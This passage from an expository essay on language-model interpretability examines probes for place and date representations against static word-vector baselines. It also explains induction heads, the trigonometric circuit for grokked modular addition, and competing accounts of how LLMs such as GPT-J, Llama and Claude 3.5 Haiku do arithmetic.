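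Barenholtz predicted the latitude and longitude of each new place in the real list from the average position of its true country. The R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2's 0.88 for both. A model could therefore reach Llama-2's score by usually identifying the right country, without any information about where places are within it.

To measure what the probes captured beyond a place's country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, then correlated what remained. A probe that predicted only the country's average would score 0. GloVe scored 0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and Llama-2 0.35 and 0.23. He concluded that all of them order places poorly within countries.

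Another of Barenholtz's results makes me doubt this for Llama-2. A probe trained on the whole world mostly learns the distances between countries, because these dominate its errors. When he removed from the activations everything that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what static vectors could predict, they fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 encodes considerably more about positions within countries than the original probe recovered, and most of it is not in averaged word vectors. Barenholtz reports this test only for the two language models. Results for the article vectors would be useful too.

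Llama-2-7B's score of 0.80 on Gurnee and Tegmark's list of American places fits this reading, because all of the places are in one country. But the same objection can be made about states instead of countries, and Barenholtz did not test static vectors on that list.

His argument is weaker for dates. Knowing the century in which each person died gives an R² of almost exactly 1, because the list covers nearly 3,000 years. No vectors gave a meaningful order within centuries, but this is expected, since Llama-2's median error was 95 years on the full comparison. Placing every figure in the right century would still give a decent timeline. However, the model might store the centuries as unordered labels, which the probe then puts in order.

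Barenholtz tested for this by leaving out much larger groups than Gurnee and Tegmark had. He divided the historical figures into five periods and left out one at a time. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, slightly better than the score of zero that guessing the average would give. The static vectors all scored below zero.

Every probe failed when tested on continents left out of its training. Llama-2's scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when the places were split at random. This may be too hard a test for longitude. Even if a model represented places on a perfect globe, longitude would not be a weighted sum of a place's coordinates on it, and a linear probe trained without the Americas would probably put them in the wrong hemisphere. That problem doesn't apply to latitude. If Llama-2 had one consistent north-south direction for the whole world,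 the probe should have placed Africa or Europe at roughly the right latitude, but it did not.

### Why co-occurrence contains a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why static vectors do so well. They assume that how often two words i and j occur together depends on how common each word is and on how far apart the things they name are:

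P_ij = P_i · P_j · C(d)

P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the words, d is the distance between them in time or space, and C is a function that typically falls as d grows. Under this assumption, "1850" and "1860" co-occur as strongly as "1920" and "1930", after adjusting for word frequency, because both pairs are ten years apart. Karkada and colleagues found that real text roughly fits this assumption for years and months.

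They proved that word vectors learned from such counts must vary in waves along the timeline. One component goes through a single slow wave between the earliest and latest year, and others oscillate progressively faster. A linear probe can recover the year by adding these waves together to approximate a straight line, and each additional wave makes the result more precise. The same reasoning applies to maps, with waves in two dimensions. The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

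The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two month names from the text. Many other words vary in frequency with the season, and each carries some information about where a month belongs in the year.

Word co-occurrence statistics themselves contain a rough map of places, just as they contain a rough layout of the colours. This undermines the contrast between maps and statistics that both sides began with. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), for example, argues that the maps from Llama-2 suggest something beyond mere statistical associations. Evidence that a model learned its geography from co-occurrence would not show that it lacks a map. It would leave open how precise the map is and whether the model can use it.

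### Whether the models use the coordinates

Barenholtz acknowledges that his baseline can't show whether a model uses the information about places and dates, because static vectors only show what information is available. To test for use, Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found one in the 7B model whose signal correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model unfinished sentences saying that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's output at different values, which changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

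They also switched off a neuron that responds to location and looked for the Wikipedia passages where this harmed the model's predictions most. In five of the ten worst cases, the word to be predicted was "Europe", as in a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The neuron clearly affects the model's predictions about geography, but a neuron that only marked places as European would produce the same result.

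In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited whole activations in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Much as Li and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT, they used a probe's gradients to move a city's represented position closer to its true one or further away. The models got better at predicting the city's country when the position moved closer, and worse when it moved away. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models use an internal model of space. The edits show that the directions a probe finds affect the output. But true coordinates nearly determine the country, so an edit towards them could improve the prediction just by strengthening a country label.

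Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, proposed a better test. Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis argued that if Llama-2 used that map, it should give wrong distances between those cities and correctly placed ones, and he bet heavily that it wouldn't. The probe may be partly responsible for the misplaced cities, because a linear probe tends to place an American name somewhere between America and the rest of the world when the activations don't clearly indicate its location. Researchers could avoid this problem by editing the activations to move Oslo to Tromsø's position, without changing the country, and then asking the model how far Oslo is from Bergen.

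## Circuits that continue repeated patterns and add numbers

Editing Llama-2's internal representation of Oslo's position could show that the model's answers depend on that representation, but not how the model calculates the distance between two positions. Probes and interventions leave most of the computation between input and output unexplained, so researchers can agree that Othello-GPT represents the board and still disagree about whether it applies rules.

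A circuit is a set of network parts that together carry out a computation someone can describe. A correct description lets a researcher predict the model's output on inputs nobody has tried and work out which parts the model needs.

### Two attention heads and a repeated string

At each position, an attention head computes a score for every earlier position, based on the activations at the two positions. It then adds information from the high-scoring positions to the current activation.

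*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied small language models that contain only attention layers. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer adds patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier A and a current B make C more likely. Both kinds of pattern can be written as tables of token statistics. Models with two layers learned something that can't be written as such a table.

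Suppose the input is "plum seven under Leeds blue plum", a string of random words that has just begun to repeat. The next word should be "seven". A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, then compares the current token with these copies.

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Matches the current "plum" |
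|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | (nothing) | no |
| 2 | seven | plum | yes |
| 3 | under | seven | no |
| 4 | Leeds | under | no |
| 5 | blue | Leeds | no |
| 6 | plum | blue | (current position) |

The induction head attends to position 2 because the copy there matches the current token, and it raises the probability of "seven", the token at that position. A standard model needs more than one layer to do this, because the activation at position 2 initially holds no information about the token before it.

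Elhage and colleagues tested this on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the positions the theory predicts. Co-occurrence counts from training could not predict the order of such a sequence; at best, they would favour "tree" or "jam" after "plum". The circuit works for any A and B, so it also passes a severe test on unfamiliar inputs.

This refutes the claim that language models only repeat memorised sequences or n-gram counts. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they learn only surface statistics in Kenneth Li's broad sense, because "what followed this token before will follow it again" is a regularity among tokens. A random string has no meaning, so Bender and Koller's octopus could continue a repeated one without knowing what any word means. The rule also produces wrong predictions when the text stops repeating. *In-context Learning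 and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". Models got worse at predicting "Potter" during the stage of training in which induction heads form.

### Removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues asked how much of in-context learning comes from induction heads. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, and they measured it as the model's loss on the 50th token minus its loss on the 500th. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A difference of 0.4 means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

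In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, in the same period that induction heads appeared. One-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers changed the design so a single head could match the token before each earlier position, one-layer models improved too.

The best evidence comes from ablation, which means running the trained model without a particular part. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. In small models that also have ordinary layers of neurons, ablation showed that the heads contribute, but Olsson and colleagues called it only suggestive that they are the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their largest models. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

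| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with neurons | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested somewhat larger models by switching off all their induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little or no effect. Induction heads are therefore still important in models of this size, though the largest model apparently had some other way of making predictions. Artificial sequences also favour induction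 heads more than ordinary text does.

In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random strings but also match more loosely. When a text repeats a sentence in another language, one of these heads attends to the corresponding words. Another was tested on made-up lines, each containing two words and a number that labels their combination of categories. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", matching the months rather than the repeated word "bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. This matching is more interesting than copying because it depends on what earlier layers have computed about the words, but Olsson and colleagues showed only a few chosen examples and did not test them with ablations.

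Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explained how training produces an induction head in a simplified two-layer model. They proved that training changes the model's parameters along at most 19 directions, and found that three of these account for its appearance. The time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length.

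### Addition on a circle

A less obvious computation than copying comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock because dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

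The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

The network that emerged uses trigonometry. It first converts the numbers a and b into the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb, which places each number on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two angles with the addition formulas:

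cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, meaning c is the right remainder.

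A smaller case with 7 in place of 113 shows the steps. Let a = 3 and b = 6, so the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. With k = 1, the angle for 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the angle for 6 has cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The formulas give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, the same values as for 2. The table shows the scores for all seven answers, using two frequencies.

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
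|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, 2 already scores highest, but only by 0.38 over its neighbours. Adding a second frequency increases the lead to 1.60, because only the right answer gets the top score at both frequencies. With 113 possible answers, neighbours on the circle are much closer together, so extra frequencies matter more. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

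They checked this description against the network's parameters and activations. A sum of five cosines of the predicted form accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 433 of its 512 neurons followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

The ablations are more convincing because they test which components the network's performance depends on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, though it was already tiny. If the description is right, the output should also depend on just ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers (ln 113 ≈ 4.73).

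Nanda and colleagues used the same measurements to explain the delayed jump. They tracked how well the network did with only its five frequencies and found that the trigonometric circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen sums improved. The network held both the circuit and the memorised answers for thousands of passes, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers. They attributed the removal to weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks a network's parameters and so favours a solution that needs smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised.

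A network can therefore memorize answers first and later replace them with a method that works on sums it has never seen, with 100% accuracy on the training data at both stages. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training to predict tokens can only produce stored associations.

### What a toy network can show

This network was trained on one task with only 12,769 possible inputs, and training went through the same few examples thousands of times. A model of ordinary text has to handle many tasks with the same parameters, and training may never push it hard enough on any one of them to replace a rough method with an exact one. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

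Even small networks don't always learn the same method for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier research found that changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms. One of these is the "Pizza" algorithm, an alternative to the method above, which later researchers named the "Clock".

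How a researcher describes a network also affects whether its method looks orderly. Modular multiplication had seemed messier than addition because the networks appeared to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this came from analysing them in terms suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. For example, 2 corresponds to 3² and 6 to 3³, so their product corresponds to 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, and once the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they could see that the network used a few clear frequencies. Nanda's later discovery about Othello-GPT was similar, since the network's representation of the board looked nonlinear only under the labels "black" and "white".

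None of this establishes what a language model does with "226 − 68 =".

### Many rough rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined that question in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, without extra training on arithmetic. They replaced parts of each model's activations with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure.

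About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for each operation. Most responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call each such pattern a heuristic and classified 91% of the important neurons this way.

Several heuristics together can narrow down an answer that no single one gives. For 226 − 68, suppose one group of neurons boosts results from 150 to 180, a second boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only the correct answer, 158, gets a boost from all three.

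To test the account, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type and compared problems that fit those neurons' pattern with problems that didn't. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on the others. The model still often answered correctly, presumably because the other heuristics remained. Switching off neurons from several heuristics relevant to a problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from irrelevant heuristics.

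The model's mistakes were harder to explain. Problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons than problems it got right, and the neurons' combined boost to the correct answer was only slightly lower for the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers, much as Lin and colleagues had concluded about Othello-GPT. They also looked for a delayed switch like the one in modular addition. In Pythia, heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage at which the model did arithmetic well, and the final set of heuristics developed gradually from those early ones.

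One weakness is that the researchers chose the types of heuristic themselves and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. A neuron that is active for even numbers fits a heuristic about evenness, but it would fit a description in terms of waves with a period of 2 equally well.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, the activation for a number a is close to a combination of a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle as a increases, and adding the linear term a turns the circle into a helix. The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, and the one with T = 2 represents whether the number is even.

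To add 27 and 38, a model could add turns around each circle, as if moving a clock hand. On the circle with T = 10, 27 is seven tenths of a turn and 38 is eight tenths. Together they end at five tenths, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the hand ends near 65. An imprecise reading of that position might allow anything from 60 to 69, but only 65 ends in 5. The straight component can distinguish 65 from 165. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use the circles for precision, because preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would add much less accurately with the straight component alone.

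The researchers tested the helix by changing the model's activations. While the model worked on a problem whose first number was not *a*, they replaced that number's activation with the value the helix formula gives for *a*. They then measured how much this raised the score of the answer that would be correct for *a*. The table compares this increase with the results of inserting the real activation for *a* and two other approximations of it. One uses principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and the other uses a polynomial in *a*.

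| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserves most of what the model uses and does better than principal components. It does worse on the other three tasks, so the activations must contain something else that matters for those tasks.

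In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for a and b to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models use the Clock algorithm. They showed that the model holds the input and the result in the form the Clock requires, but they could not isolate the addition itself, the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b. They only guessed that this step uses the trigonometric formulas.

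### One method or several

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which identifies interpretable concepts, called features, inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and traces how they combine into circuits. A review of the paper reports that the model adds with learned heuristics and "lookup table" features, not with a standard algorithm. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. It contributes to both 36 + 59 and 16 + 89, so it isn't a memorised sum. It determines only the last digit, and other features have to supply the rest.

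The three accounts agree more than their titles suggest. None describes the column addition that children learn, and none finds a stored list of sums. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a model could have read most of them in training, so right answers alone would not rule out memorisation. But each neuron that responds to a range, a last digit or evenness is used in many sums, which a stored list would not require.

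The accounts differ over whether these parts form a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark see a general algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues consider wave-like features only part of a wider collection of rules. They disagree partly because Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations, and the helix works best for addition and subtraction. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use at once.

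The missing step could be trigonometry, which can turn two last digits into the last digit of their sum, or a lookup in a table of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The feature for 6 and 9 would be one entry in that table. Both methods would produce the same helix for the sum, but damaging parts of the model might show which one it uses. Removing one table entry should affect only sums with those two last digits, while disturbing a trigonometric rotation should shift many answers slightly.

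GPT-J got 80.5% of the two-digit sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The errors don't show whether the models recalled sums from a memorized table or computed them with a clock-like method, because either would produce mistakes if it were imprecise.

Both studies with published accuracy tests also used only numbers that fit in a single token, so neither the helix nor the heuristics explain how a model would add two twenty-digit numbers. Column addition works for numbers of any length because it handles one digit at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit as a separate token, must need additional steps to combine the digits.
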